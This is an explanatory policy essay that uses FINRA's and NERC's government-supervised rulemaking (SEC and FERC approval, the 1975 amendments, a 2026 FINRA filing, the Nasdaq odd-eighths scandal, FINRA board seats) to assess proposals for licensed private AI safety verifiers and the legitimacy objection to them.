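# FINRA and NERC as Models of Government-Approved Private Standard Setting for AI

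## Private rule-writers and the legitimacy objection

A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a private body that has legal power to write and enforce rules for an industry, supervised by a government agency. The United States has used this arrangement since the 1930s. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for stockbrokers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does similar work for the high-voltage power grid. Most of their rules become binding only after a federal agency approves them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does this for FINRA, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) does it for NERC.

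Several proposals would give private organizations a comparable role in AI safety. An AI verifier is a private organization, licensed or recognized by government, that checks whether AI developers meet safety standards and may also write those standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers (Weil, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, 2026). That September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on FINRA, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

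If a private verifier writes the safety standard it also checks developers against, it is unclear what gives that standard authority over developers and the public, who live with whatever risk it allows. FINRA and NERC suggest one possible answer, since in both cases a public agency reviews the private draft before it becomes a binding rule.

### Licensing the regulator

The idea of a licensed private regulator for AI comes largely from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic; Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. They thought governments were too slow and lacked the expertise to regulate AI in detail, but they did not want to leave regulation to the companies, because self-regulation lacks political accountability.

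In *Regulatory Markets*, the final version of their argument, Hadfield and Clark (2026) identify two gaps in existing AI policy. The first is a "technical deficit", in which AI law asks for systems that are "fair" or "robust" without defining those terms. Canada's toy rules are far more exact. They fail a plush toy if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres within seven seconds. Governments have mostly hoped that private standards bodies would fill in the detail for AI, and this produces the second gap, a "democratic deficit", in which people who answer to no electorate settle questions of value.

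Their remedy is a market in regulation. Government sets an outcome, either as a number (an accident rate for self-driving cars, say) or as a principle. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, though they may choose which one and switch later. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalizes violations. Its authority comes partly from its contracts with clients and partly from government permission to impose requirements and collect fines. Government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. Regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency, since the licence fixes how much safety they must deliver.

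*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of the idea. Under this proposal, a legislature creates a commission, whose members might include the head of NIST, the federal standards institute, alongside appointees of Congress and the president. The commission licenses technically credible private bodies that are independent of industry. These bodies publish safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that opts in and passes gets a safe harbor from tort liability, so people injured by a user of its model cannot sue the developer for damages. The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

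Hadfield and Clark have developers pay the regulator's fees, while Ball expects private money, possibly including philanthropy, to support the verifiers. The proposals also leave government different powers. Hadfield and Clark have government choose the outcomes. Ball's commission would mainly grant and revoke licences. Ball would deny it broad rulemaking authority, so it could close a verifier but could not rewrite a bad paragraph in the verifier's standards. In both schemes government approves the rule-writer but not each rule, whereas the SEC and FERC approve rules one by one.

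### The objection

The legitimacy objection holds that private bodies lack the right to set AI safety rules because the public neither chose them nor can hold them to account. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A rule may bind people only if they agreed to it, or if its makers answer to them.
2. An AI safety standard binds developers, who must meet it, and also affects everyone exposed to the risks it permits.
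3. Writing the standard involves deciding how much risk is acceptable and in exchange for what, which is a political choice.
4. The public has not agreed to the verifier's standards, and the verifier does not answer to the public.
5. So the verifier has no right to set them, however expert it may be.

The argument depends heavily on its third step. Hadfield and Clark accept that step for much of AI, but they also give the best counterexample. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private society, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. The goal of preventing explosions did not need to be settled by a vote. They contrast this with a 2021 report on bias from the International Organization for Standardization, a private network of national standards bodies. The report offers statistical measures for a harm that judges, juries and specialized regulators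 otherwise assess under discrimination law.

Catastrophic AI risk falls somewhere between the two. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help someone build a biological weapon, and to that extent the problem resembles the boiler case. People disagree about how much residual risk to tolerate and how many legitimate questions from biologists a model may refuse to reduce it. Engineers can measure both the risk and the refusals, but that gives them no special claim to decide how to trade one off against the other.

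Developers consent to Ball's scheme, which answers the fourth step of the objection for them but not for the people their models harm. A person robbed by a fraudster who used a certified model never opted in, yet loses the right to sue the developer because the developer met a privately written standard. An elected legislature would have created the safe harbor, which gives the scheme some legitimacy, but the verifier would have decided what a developer must do to qualify.

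Hadfield and Clark answer the same step differently, arguing that government's choice of outcomes makes the delegation legitimate because the private regulator only finds the means. How well this works depends on how specific the outcome is. An accident rate leaves a private regulator little room to make policy, but their own example from frontier AI leaves a great deal. In it, government convenes an expert group to license firms that do red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), under the principle that the testing "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to people seeking help with biological weapons. The expert group would judge what counts as high confidence and refine the principle over time. That is real public control, but in the early years the testing firms' own methods would determine most of the standard's substance. Government can specify less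 in advance when a risk is newer, so it has to leave more to the private rules.

One can also attack the first step by denying that legitimacy depends only on who made a rule. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy (government *by* the people) when its decisions respond to the preferences of the governed, and output legitimacy (government *for* the people) when its policies solve common problems effectively. A defender of private verifiers can appeal to output legitimacy and argue that if their standards prevent more harm than an agency's would, that is a reason to accept them.

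In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt adds throughput to input and output as a third criterion of legitimacy. Throughput concerns whether the process of governing is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Schmidt finds that good procedure does little to make up for bad results or thin participation, while bad procedure can undermine legitimacy. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) argues that throughput is indispensable even though it cannot replace the other two.

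A new AI verifier cannot yet justify its authority by its results, because it has no record. Since the harms of most concern are rare, even several years without one would be weak evidence that its standards were good. Its claim to authority must therefore rest mainly on fair process at first, meaning input and throughput together. FINRA and NERC have existed long enough to be judged on their results as well.

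### Five tests

"Fair process" is too vague to settle much. It breaks down into five questions that one can put to any private rule-writer.

1. Is there authority from an elected legislature? A statute should give the body its task and set limits on it. An industry's own decision to form a club does not pass.
2. Does an accountable official make the final decision? Someone whom elected leaders appoint, and whom the public can blame through them, should decide whether a rule takes effect.
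3. Are the writers independent of the regulated firms? This covers who sits on the board, who drafts, who pays, and where the staff worked before.
4. Can affected people take part? Customers and bystanders need a way to be heard before the rule is final, along with the firms.
5. Are reasons given and open to review? The body should explain its choice in public, and a court or agency should be able to overturn it.

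A body can pass some of these tests and fail others. Ball's verifiers would pass the first, because a legislature authorizes the whole scheme. They would only partly pass the second at best, since public officials would decide who may write standards but not which standards apply. Ball requires verifiers to publish their standards but deliberately sets few rules for how they write them, so whether they pass the fourth and fifth tests would depend mostly on each verifier's choices.

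The third test concerns capture, which occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in 1971. Capture can happen without bribery. Ball writes that it often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and firms, especially in technical fields, where the firms know more and the regulator finds it hard not to defer to them. Hadfield and Clark add lobbying, campaign finance and shared professional networks as causes. All of this happens to government agencies too. Ball also argues that a single federal AI regulator would attract pressure from many groups besides AI companies, such as lawyers, health care providers and other professions with incomes to protect.

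Private verifiers have the added problem that their clients can leave. Weil compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped for favorable ratings and the agencies were under pressure to be lenient. A verifier that depends on repeat business from a few developers would face the same pressure, and competition between verifiers would make it worse.

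The proposals include safeguards. When Ball's commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer that verifier certified loses its safe harbor, so a careful developer has reason to avoid a lax verifier. Ball also suggests making staff sell their holdings in AI companies and capping the share of staff who come from the industry. Hadfield and Clark expect rival regulators to expose one another's cheating, and note that government would have to oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of what might be a thousand companies. They acknowledge that none of this works if government neglects that oversight. They cite as warnings the rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed repeated reports from government inspectors that federal oversight was inadequate.

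Weil doubts that policing private verifiers is feasible at all, because it takes a public body that can second-guess technical judgments and withstand powerful firms. If government could create such a body, much of the reason for using private verifiers would disappear. This argument seems to me too sweeping as a general rule, but it is a serious warning.

Judging a finished standard usually takes less expertise than writing one, and an agency can ask the author to explain the hard parts. American law on brokers and the power grid is based on this assumption.

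### FINRA, the SEC, NERC and FERC

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation that took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Its rules cover, among other things, what a broker must find out about a customer, how a firm supervises its staff, and what a firm may put in an advertisement. FINRA also inspects, investigates and fines firms, and can expel them. Membership is nominally private, but Frazier notes in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026) that most broker-dealers cannot do business without it, so expulsion may mean leaving the industry.

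The SEC is the federal agency that supervises FINRA, the stock exchanges and much else in the securities markets. Congress created it in 1934, and the president fills its five seats with the Senate's consent. Most FINRA rule changes need the SEC's approval. Some take effect when FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend those for a set period afterward. Since 1975 the SEC has also had broad power to change, delete or add to the rules of FINRA (or, before 2007, its predecessor) on its own initiative.

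NERC is a nonprofit corporation too. Electric utilities founded it in 1968, after the Northeast blackout of 1965, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In 2005 Congress provided for binding standards, and the first took effect in 2007. These reliability standards are technical rules for companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, and they cover matters such as keeping trees away from transmission lines, training control-room operators and protecting control systems from cyberattack. NERC can fine companies that break them.

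FERC, which regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales, supervises NERC. Like the SEC, it has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent. A reliability standard binds no one in the United States until FERC approves it. FERC can remand a proposed standard it finds inadequate, sending it back to NERC for changes. It can also order NERC to produce a standard on a subject that NERC has neglected.

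The main difference between the two systems is that FERC cannot write the standard itself. An April 2026 article in Lawfare describes SROs as operating under rules subject to government "approval and modification", which is true of FINRA, but the government can only approve NERC's standards, not modify them. If the private body keeps submitting a rule that its supervising agency thinks is too weak, either agency can reject it, but only the SEC can end the dispute by amending the rule. FERC can explain what is wrong with the draft and demand another, but NERC will write that one too, and any standard already in force stays in force until FERC accepts a new one.

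## SEC approval of brokers' rules, 1934 to 1975

The SEC gained its power to rewrite private bodies' rules over about four decades. Congress gave the agency partial control over the stock exchanges in 1934 and over brokers who traded outside them in 1938, but did not put both under one system until 1975.

### Three laws

For more than a century the New York Stock Exchange made its own rules and judged its own members. After the crash of 1929, a Senate inquiry, led from 1933 by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora, exposed groups of traders who had rigged share prices while the exchange did little to stop them. Congress responded with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (the Exchange Act), which created the SEC and made exchanges register with it, but let them keep writing their own rules. An exchange had to send the SEC a copy of each rule change but did not have to wait for approval. If the SEC wanted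 to change a rule, it first had to ask the exchange to do so. If the exchange refused, the SEC could impose the change after a hearing, but only on subjects listed in the Act, such as trading hours, commission rates and members' financial soundness, or on similar matters.

Many securities never traded on an exchange. Thousands of dealers in towns across the country bought and sold them "over the counter", meaning directly with customers and one another. Congress doubted that a government agency could police all these dealers. In 1938, the Senate committee considering the question thought direct supervision would require many more SEC branch offices, a lot of public money and minutely detailed rules. It also wanted someone to deal with conduct that was unfair but not clearly illegal.

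The Maloney Act of 1938 added section 15A to the Exchange Act. It allowed dealers to form an association, register it with the SEC and discipline one another through it. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, registered in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but Congress gave dealers a commercial reason to join. Under a provision that is still in the U.S. Code, an association may forbid its members to give a nonmember dealer better prices than they give the general public. Dealers who stayed out therefore paid the same prices as the public. In 1983 Congress required almost every broker who deals with the public to join.

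The SEC had closer control over the NASD's rules than over those of the exchanges. The NASD had to submit new rules to the SEC, and they took effect on the thirtieth day unless the SEC disapproved them. The SEC could also cancel existing rules, but it could add rules only on a few subjects, such as how the NASD chose its directors. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it.

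By the early 1970s this arrangement seemed to place too much trust in the industry. In the late 1960s trading grew faster than brokers' ability to process the paperwork. Firms lost track of which securities belonged to which customers, and many failed. The exchanges, which were supposed to check their members' finances, had let weak firms keep operating. The New York Stock Exchange also made its members charge fixed minimum commissions, which would have been illegal price-fixing in most industries. The SEC tolerated this for decades before abolishing fixed rates on May 1, 1975.

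The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 became law five weeks later. According to an editorial note to the US Code, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the old section 19 of the Exchange Act covered only the SEC's powers over exchanges and securities. The new section 19 covered the registration, responsibilities and oversight of SROs in general. From then on, an exchange or the NASD normally needed the SEC's approval to change a rule, and it was no longer enough that the SEC had not objected. The SEC could also amend an SRO's rules on any subject within the purposes of the Act without first asking the SRO to do so.

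### From filing to approval

Congress has revised section 19 since then, mainly in 2010, but its outline is the same. The current text is in the U.S. Code under the title *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*.

An SRO first files the text of the proposed change with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC has seven business days to return a filing that is not in the right form, or 21 days if the filing is unusually long and is complex or raises novel issues. Otherwise it must publish a notice "as soon as practicable" and take public comments. An SRO can keep the SEC from delaying the notice by posting the proposal on its own website. The SEC then has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. If it misses that date, its deadline for deciding on the proposal is counted from the day of the web posting.

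The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, disapprove it or open proceedings, in which it tells the SRO what grounds for disapproval it is considering and gives the SRO a chance to respond. The SEC can extend the 45 days to 90 if it publishes its reasons or the SRO consents. Once it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 if it extends the period on the same terms. It cannot approve the rule in the first 30 days after publication unless it finds good cause and publishes the reason.

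A rule counts as approved if the SEC misses a deadline for acting on it. Congress added this provision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and it partly restores the 1938 principle that the SEC's silence counts as consent, though with a much longer wait. A rule can therefore bind brokers, and shape how they treat their customers, without any public official having decided that it should. The SEC can easily avoid this by acting on time, but the provision still leaves a gap in a system whose claim to authority rests on public approval.

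The SEC must approve a rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act and the SEC's own regulations, and must disapprove it if it cannot make that finding, so the SRO should lose in a doubtful case. But the SEC is not supposed to ask whether it would have written the rule differently, or whether a stricter one would protect investors better. FINRA's rules must be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation, promote "just and equitable principles of trade" and protect investors and the public interest. A lenient rule and a strict rule on the same subject could both meet those requirements, and FINRA chooses which to propose.

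### Rules that take effect on filing

An SRO can skip advance approval when it interprets an existing rule, sets a fee or deals with its own administration. The SEC can add other categories by regulation, and has added broad ones. Under its Rule 19b-4, an SRO can make a change effective immediately if the change does not significantly affect investor protection or burden competition, though the SRO normally has to wait 30 days before applying it.

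The SEC has 60 days from the filing to suspend the new rule. It can do this without a hearing, and no court can review the suspension, but the SEC must then hold the same proceedings as for an ordinary filing. Anything the SRO did under the rule before the suspension remains valid. After the 60 days, the SEC can change the rule against the SRO's wishes only by using its override power.

The statute makes SEC approval the default, but lately more rule changes have taken effect immediately, without prior approval. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists ten releases between October 26 and December 1, 2026. Seven announced changes with immediate effectiveness, one approved a rule, one opened proceedings, and one invited comments on a new proposal. Several of the seven dealt with the mechanics of overnight trading. Others changed FINRA's rules on binary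 options (all-or-nothing bets on a price or event) and on the certificate in which a firm's chief executive vouches each year for its compliance procedures. Ten releases are a small sample, and a simple count gives a minor fix the same weight as a major rule.

### One filing, January to July 2026

Filing SR-FINRA-2026-002 went through the longer approval process. It mainly concerned Rule 5110, which limits what underwriters, the firms that sell a company's new securities to the public, can take as payment. Underwriters sometimes take part of their payment in securities, and the rule forbids any payment that nobody can value. If a security had no public offering price, a firm could use the market price only where there was a "bona fide public market". That test depended on trading volume and the number of publicly held shares, and firms found it hard to apply.

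FINRA proposed to use the closing price on a US exchange or a recognized foreign market instead. It also wanted to stop counting some investments by underwriters' affiliates as payment. Rule 5123 requires brokers to file documents with FINRA for private placements, which are sales of securities outside a public offering, unless an exemption applies. FINRA proposed to exempt sales to certain family offices and other entities with more than $5 million.

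FINRA had already published a draft for consultation in December 2024 and received six comments, according to its account in the Federal Register (2026). The American Bar Association warned that a drafting error would leave the new valuation method without effect, and FINRA corrected the wording. FINRA rejected a request from Intellivest, another commenter, to exempt private placements sold to any "accredited investor", a category that includes wealthy individuals. Fewer than 4 percent of the placements filed from 2022 to 2024 were open to anyone else, so the exemption would have hidden almost the whole market from FINRA.

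The proposal then went to the SEC:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | FINRA files the proposal | |
| January 27 | SEC issues its notice | |
| January 30 | Notice appears in the Federal Register | 0 |
| February 20 | Comment period closes | 21 |
| March 12 | FINRA agrees to move the first deadline to April 30 | 41 |
| April 23 | SEC opens proceedings | 83 |
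| July 24 | SEC approves the rule | 175 |

The SEC wrote in its April *Order Instituting Proceedings To Determine Whether To Approve or Disapprove* (2026) that it had reached no conclusions about the rule and wanted more analysis and comment on whether the change was consistent with the Exchange Act. It did not identify a particular defect. The order gave the SEC more time, because FINRA's proposal would otherwise have become law by default a week later. Nobody submitted a comment in the new round.

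The SEC issued its final decision, *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rules 5110* (2026), five days before the 180-day limit. The order left the rule substantially as FINRA had proposed it, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *FINRA Rule 5110 and Rule 5123 Amendments Approved by the SEC* (2026). FINRA lists December 21, 2026, as the effective date for Rule 5110, two years after the first draft.

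The SEC gave a reason for approving each amendment, but it relied heavily on FINRA's own statements. One amendment, for example, covers debt-for-equity exchanges, in which a lender takes shares in return for a loan and an underwriter sells them to the public. FINRA had been exempting these deals case by case, and the SEC accepted FINRA's statement that the exemptions had worked well for companies and investors. The order cites two comment letters, both from industry associations that supported the change.

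An amendment this small may not warrant more scrutiny than that. From 2022 to 2024, FINRA received only 15 requests to exempt debt-for-equity exchanges. Still, the case shows how much an agency can come to depend on the private body's knowledge of its own industry, even with six months to review a filing. Because no one opposed this filing, we can't tell from it how closely the SEC would examine a rule on which investors and brokers disagreed.

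FINRA put new fees into effect more quickly that spring. It filed them on April 28 to pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US stocks and options. The fees covered the period from May 1 and became effective as soon as the SEC received the filing. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), which invited comments, is dated May 12, when firms were already subject to the fees. The SEC had until late June to suspend them.

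A rule with immediate effectiveness takes legal effect at once, but FINRA may choose to apply it later. In July, according to an SEC notice, FINRA used this route to change its registration rule so that people who fail a broker's exam can retake it sooner. It set January 19, 2027, as the start date for the shorter waiting periods.

### Who decides at the SEC

Staff in the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, not the five commissioners, published the notice on Rule 5110, opened the proceedings and approved the rule, each time "pursuant to delegated authority". Staff handle many SRO filings this way. Since 1962 Congress has allowed the SEC to delegate such decisions, provided the commissioners keep the right to review them. One commissioner's vote is enough to bring a staff decision before the full commission.

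Delegation is common in government, and the SEC's five commissioners could not read every filing from FINRA and the exchanges. They can take over any case that worries them, but civil servants decide the routine ones. The public can hold those civil servants to account only through the commissioners who supervise them, which qualifies the idea that an accountable official makes the final decision.

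### Changing a rule over the SRO's objection

Section 19(c) lets the SEC override the rules of any SRO except a clearing agency. The SEC may do so to ensure that the SRO is fairly run, to bring its rules into line with the Exchange Act, or to otherwise further the Act's purposes.

The SEC must follow more steps to amend an SRO's rule than to reject one. It must notify the SRO and publish the exact text of its proposed amendment with its reasons. It must take written comments and give people a chance to speak, and keep a transcript of what they say. When it adopts the amendment, it must state the facts it relied on and explain how it resolved any disputed ones. The new text then counts as the SRO's rule, not the SEC's, so the SRO must enforce it like its other rules.

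The SEC used this power in 1980 to stop the stock exchanges from applying their limits on off-exchange trading to newly listed shares. In 1988 it used the power again to bar exchanges from listing companies that took voting rights away from existing shareholders, but a federal appeals court struck that rule down in 1990. The court held that the SEC could use the power only to further the purposes of the Exchange Act, which did not include regulating how voting power is distributed within companies.

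Section 19(c) also leaves the SEC free to use its other powers to regulate brokers directly. An SRO therefore cannot block government action by refusing to address a problem, and it knows this when it negotiates with SEC staff over a draft. Much of the override's value probably comes from influencing these negotiations without the SEC having to use it.

### Appeals and sanctions

The SEC supervises FINRA's enforcement as well as its rulebook. When an SRO punishes a member, refuses an applicant or bars someone from the industry, it must promptly notify the SEC. The person concerned has 30 days to ask for a review, and the SEC can start one itself. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC suspends it.

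To uphold a disciplinary penalty, the SEC must find that the person did what the SRO alleged, that this broke the rules, and that the rules and the SRO's application of them were consistent with the purposes of the Exchange Act. Otherwise, it must set the penalty aside. It can also reduce or cancel a penalty that is "excessive or oppressive" or that needlessly restricts competition. Brokers who lose can then go to a federal appeals court. These reviews protect people whom FINRA punishes, but section 19 gives no matching right of appeal to a customer who thinks FINRA treated a broker too leniently.

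The Exchange Act requires an SRO to enforce the law and its own rules against its members, and gives the SEC a separate remedy for lax enforcement. If an SRO breaks its rules, or fails to enforce them "without reasonable justification or excuse", the SEC can, after a hearing, censure it, restrict its activities, or revoke its registration or suspend it for up to a year. The SEC can also remove an officer or director who willfully breaks the rules, willfully abuses the position or fails without good reason to enforce compliance. It can suspend or expel member firms itself.

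The SEC's threat to revoke FINRA's registration is not very credible. No other association does the same job for stockbrokers in general, so the SEC would have to take over the work or find someone else to do it. The SEC can more easily censure FINRA, restrict it or remove individuals, because FINRA would keep running.

### What section 15A asks of the association

Before an association can register, the SEC must determine that it meets the conditions in section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act. It must be large enough, and spread widely enough across the country, to do the job, and it must be able to enforce the law against its members. Any registered broker or dealer must be able to join, with exceptions such as for people with certain disciplinary records. The association must allocate its fees equitably, discipline members through a fair procedure and avoid unnecessary burdens on competition.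 It may not use its rules to fix commissions or minimum profits, or to regulate matters unrelated to the Act. These last conditions guard against an industry using its public powers to run a cartel, an old danger of self-regulation.

Congress also specified some of the rulebook's contents. For instance, an association must have rules on selling securities at military bases that require brokers to make clear that the government does not endorse the product.

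The statute requires the association's rules to "assure a fair representation of its members" in choosing directors and running the association. At least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and must have no ties to a broker or dealer. Fair representation makes sense for a membership body that can fine and expel its members, and it helps answer the complaint that brokers never agreed to the rules. These requirements do much less for customers, because an association could meet them with one outsider on an industry board. Any stronger guarantee of independence has to come from the association's by-laws or from pressure by the SEC.

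## Who sits on FINRA's board, 1996 to 2026

The Exchange Act requires only one outside director, but FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. That rule grew out of a 1990s scandal over share prices on Nasdaq, a stock market that the NASD both owned and regulated.

### The missing odd eighths

American shares then traded in fractions of a dollar, usually eighths (12.5 cents). On Nasdaq, dealers called market makers each posted a price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price is the spread, which investors pay to the dealers when they trade. Many dealers competed in each popular stock, so one would expect them to undercut each other until the spread fell to an eighth.

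In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined the fractions dealers used to quote 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. If dealers picked fractions freely, about half of all quotes should have ended in an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). In 70 of the stocks, including Apple Computer and Lotus Development, almost none did. Similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges traded on all the eighths. Dealers who avoid odd eighths can quote only in quarters, which keeps the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 if the spread were an eighth of a dollar.

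Christie and Schultz tried several innocent explanations. The economist Lawrence Harris had suggested in 1991 that traders use coarser fractions to speed up bargaining. Neither that idea, trading volume, nor the other usual influences on spreads could account for the missing quotes. Christie and Schultz could not rule out tacit collusion, in which dealers keep to a convention that suits them all without an explicit deal, but a pattern in prices cannot show what the dealers intended.

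Stronger evidence came after newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz traced individual dealers' quotes for Apple and Microsoft in a follow-up paper, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), and found that virtually all the dealers had switched together.

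Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) blamed "preference trading" rather than collusion. In preference trading, brokers send their orders to a favored dealer no matter who is quoting the best price, so a dealer wins little new business by offering a better one. Godek found that the economic characteristics of each stock explained which fractions its dealers used, and that the pattern was stable over time. Preferencing may well explain how wide spreads survived among so many competitors, but it does much less to explain why dealers abandoned them on the day the newspaper stories appeared.

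### The order of August 8, 1996

The publicity set off investigations by the SEC and the Justice Department (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb 2003). The SEC could fault the NASD without settling the academic argument. In its order of August 8, 1996, the SEC found that by 1990 the NASD had information pointing to a convention of quoting in even eighths. The NASD also had evidence that some market makers retaliated against others who offered investors better prices. The NASD did not use its surveillance and enforcement staff to find out whether anyone had broken the rules.

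The SEC also found that market makers repeatedly refused to trade at the prices they had posted and reported trades late or inaccurately, and that the NASD did not do enough to stop them. It found that the NASD held some membership applicants to requirements that were not in its rules. The SEC attributed these failures partly to the "undue influence" of market makers in the NASD's regulatory work. A longer SEC report issued the same day found that market-making firms had disproportionate representation within the NASD, according to a summary in the Federal Register (1997).

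SEC approval of rules did not prevent any of this. The NASD already had good rules, including one that required dealers to honor their quotes and another that gave them 90 seconds to report a trade, but it didn't enforce them properly. An agency can review every rule before it takes effect and still miss poor enforcement for years, as the SEC did here until two academics and the newspapers forced it to act.

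The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings of misconduct. The SEC censured it but sought no fine, because the NASD had committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff. It also had to carry out 14 undertakings, several of which changed who ran the organization:

- At least half the seats on its board, on the boards of its regulatory subsidiaries and on six committees had to go to independent "public and non-industry" members. One of the six was the committee that nominated governors.
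- Its staff gained sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute. The district committees, on which local brokers sat, lost their say in whether to bring a case.
- Lawyers working as professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary hearings.
- An internal audit staff would report to a committee with a public and non-industry majority and a public governor as its chair.

"Non-industry" was a broader category than "public". Under definitions the NASD had proposed that spring (Federal Register, 1996), it included executives of companies with shares on Nasdaq, who have no stake in dealers' profits but are poor stand-ins for small investors. A governance plan from July 1996, a month before the order, already gave non-industry governors a majority on a board of nine to thirteen, though only two of them had to be public. So the order's minimum of one half applied to public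 and other non-industry governors combined. The by-laws later required public governors to outnumber industry governors.

The NASD also kept classing outside directors of brokerage firms as public after the SEC said in 1997 that they should count as industry. The outside auditor who monitored the settlement criticized the NASD for this in a final report.

### How governors get their seats

The NASD gave up its ownership of Nasdaq in 2006 and became FINRA the following year. By-law changes made for the merger divided the board between public and industry governors and reserved seven seats for firms of particular sizes, according to an SEC notice from 2016. FINRA now describes a board of 22:

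| Seats | Number | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Small-firm governors | 3 | Small member firms, by election |
| Midsize-firm governor | 1 | Midsize member firms, by election |
| Large-firm governors | 3 | Large member firms, by election |
| Other industry governors | 3 | The board |
| Public governors | 11 | The board |
| Chief executive | 1 | The board |

The three "other" industry seats go to a member of an exchange trading floor, someone from an independent dealer or an insurance company's affiliate, and someone from an investment company's affiliate. A firm counts as small if it has up to 150 registered brokers and large if it has 500 or more.

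FINRA's Nominating Committee can nominate a candidate for an elected seat, and others can get on the ballot by collecting enough petitions from member firms. Two seats came up for election in 2026, one for large firms and one for small firms. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) gave would-be candidates until May 21 to submit petitions, and the firms voted in July. Governors serve three-year terms and generally may not serve more than two in a row.

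The Nominating Committee proposes candidates for public governor, and the sitting board appoints them. Public governors must have no "material business relationship" with a broker-dealer or an SRO. This rule excludes people the industry pays, at least directly, but it does not require public governors to have represented investors or to know much about investors' problems.

FINRA's notices give different totals for the board. Its April 2026 election notice gives a range of 22 to 25 members. An announcement of four new governors refers to a 22-member board but lists 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and the chief executive, which makes 23. The 22 looks like a slip, or a count of the people then serving. BrokeAndBroker's *Mean Spirited FINRA Must Respect Membership Median* lists 24 members in 2017, 13 of them public. Every version has ten industry seats and one chief executive, while the number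 of public governors varies between 11 and 14.

FINRA's 22-member board has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. FINRA can say that public governors outnumber industry governors because staff members on the board count as neutral under a by-law change that the SEC approved in 2001. But if everyone voted and the chief executive sided with the industry, the result would be a tie. With one more public governor, making 12 out of 23, the public side could win without the chief executive.

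### Opposite complaints about the same board

Investor advocates say the industry dominates FINRA despite these numbers. In 2017 the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, examined the public governors' backgrounds in its *FINRA Governance Review*. It concluded that several were too close to the businesses they were supposed to balance. One sat on the board of Legg Mason, an asset manager, according to InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest*. PIABA also complained that FINRA rarely appointed people known mainly for protecting investors, and offered a list of alternatives.

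Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert who was not involved in the report, thought the problem was self-regulation itself. She told Financial Planning that an industry normally takes at least a generation to capture a government agency completely, but "in a self regulatory system, it takes five minutes" (*FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds*).

A FINRA spokeswoman quoted in Financial Advisor's *SEC Hires TIAA General Counsel in Midst of TIAA Sales Investigations* defended the appointment process as robust and said that every governor has a duty to be objective, whatever seat they hold. She added that governors also need to understand the issues before them. That is a fair point, because a board of complete outsiders would depend on FINRA's staff for everything. PIABA also has its own interests, since its members earn their living from claims against brokers.

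The way governors get their seats supports part of the investor advocates' case. Brokerage firms are the only outsiders that elect governors. The ten industry governors can vote on who will represent the public, and a public governor who wants a second term needs the board's support. The chair is also from the industry. Large firms re-elected Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, in July 2026, and Curtis remains chair, according to *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* (Randall, 2026). But the industry governors hold only ten of the 22 votes, so they cannot appoint a public governor, pass a rule or choose a chief executive unless some of the other governors agree.

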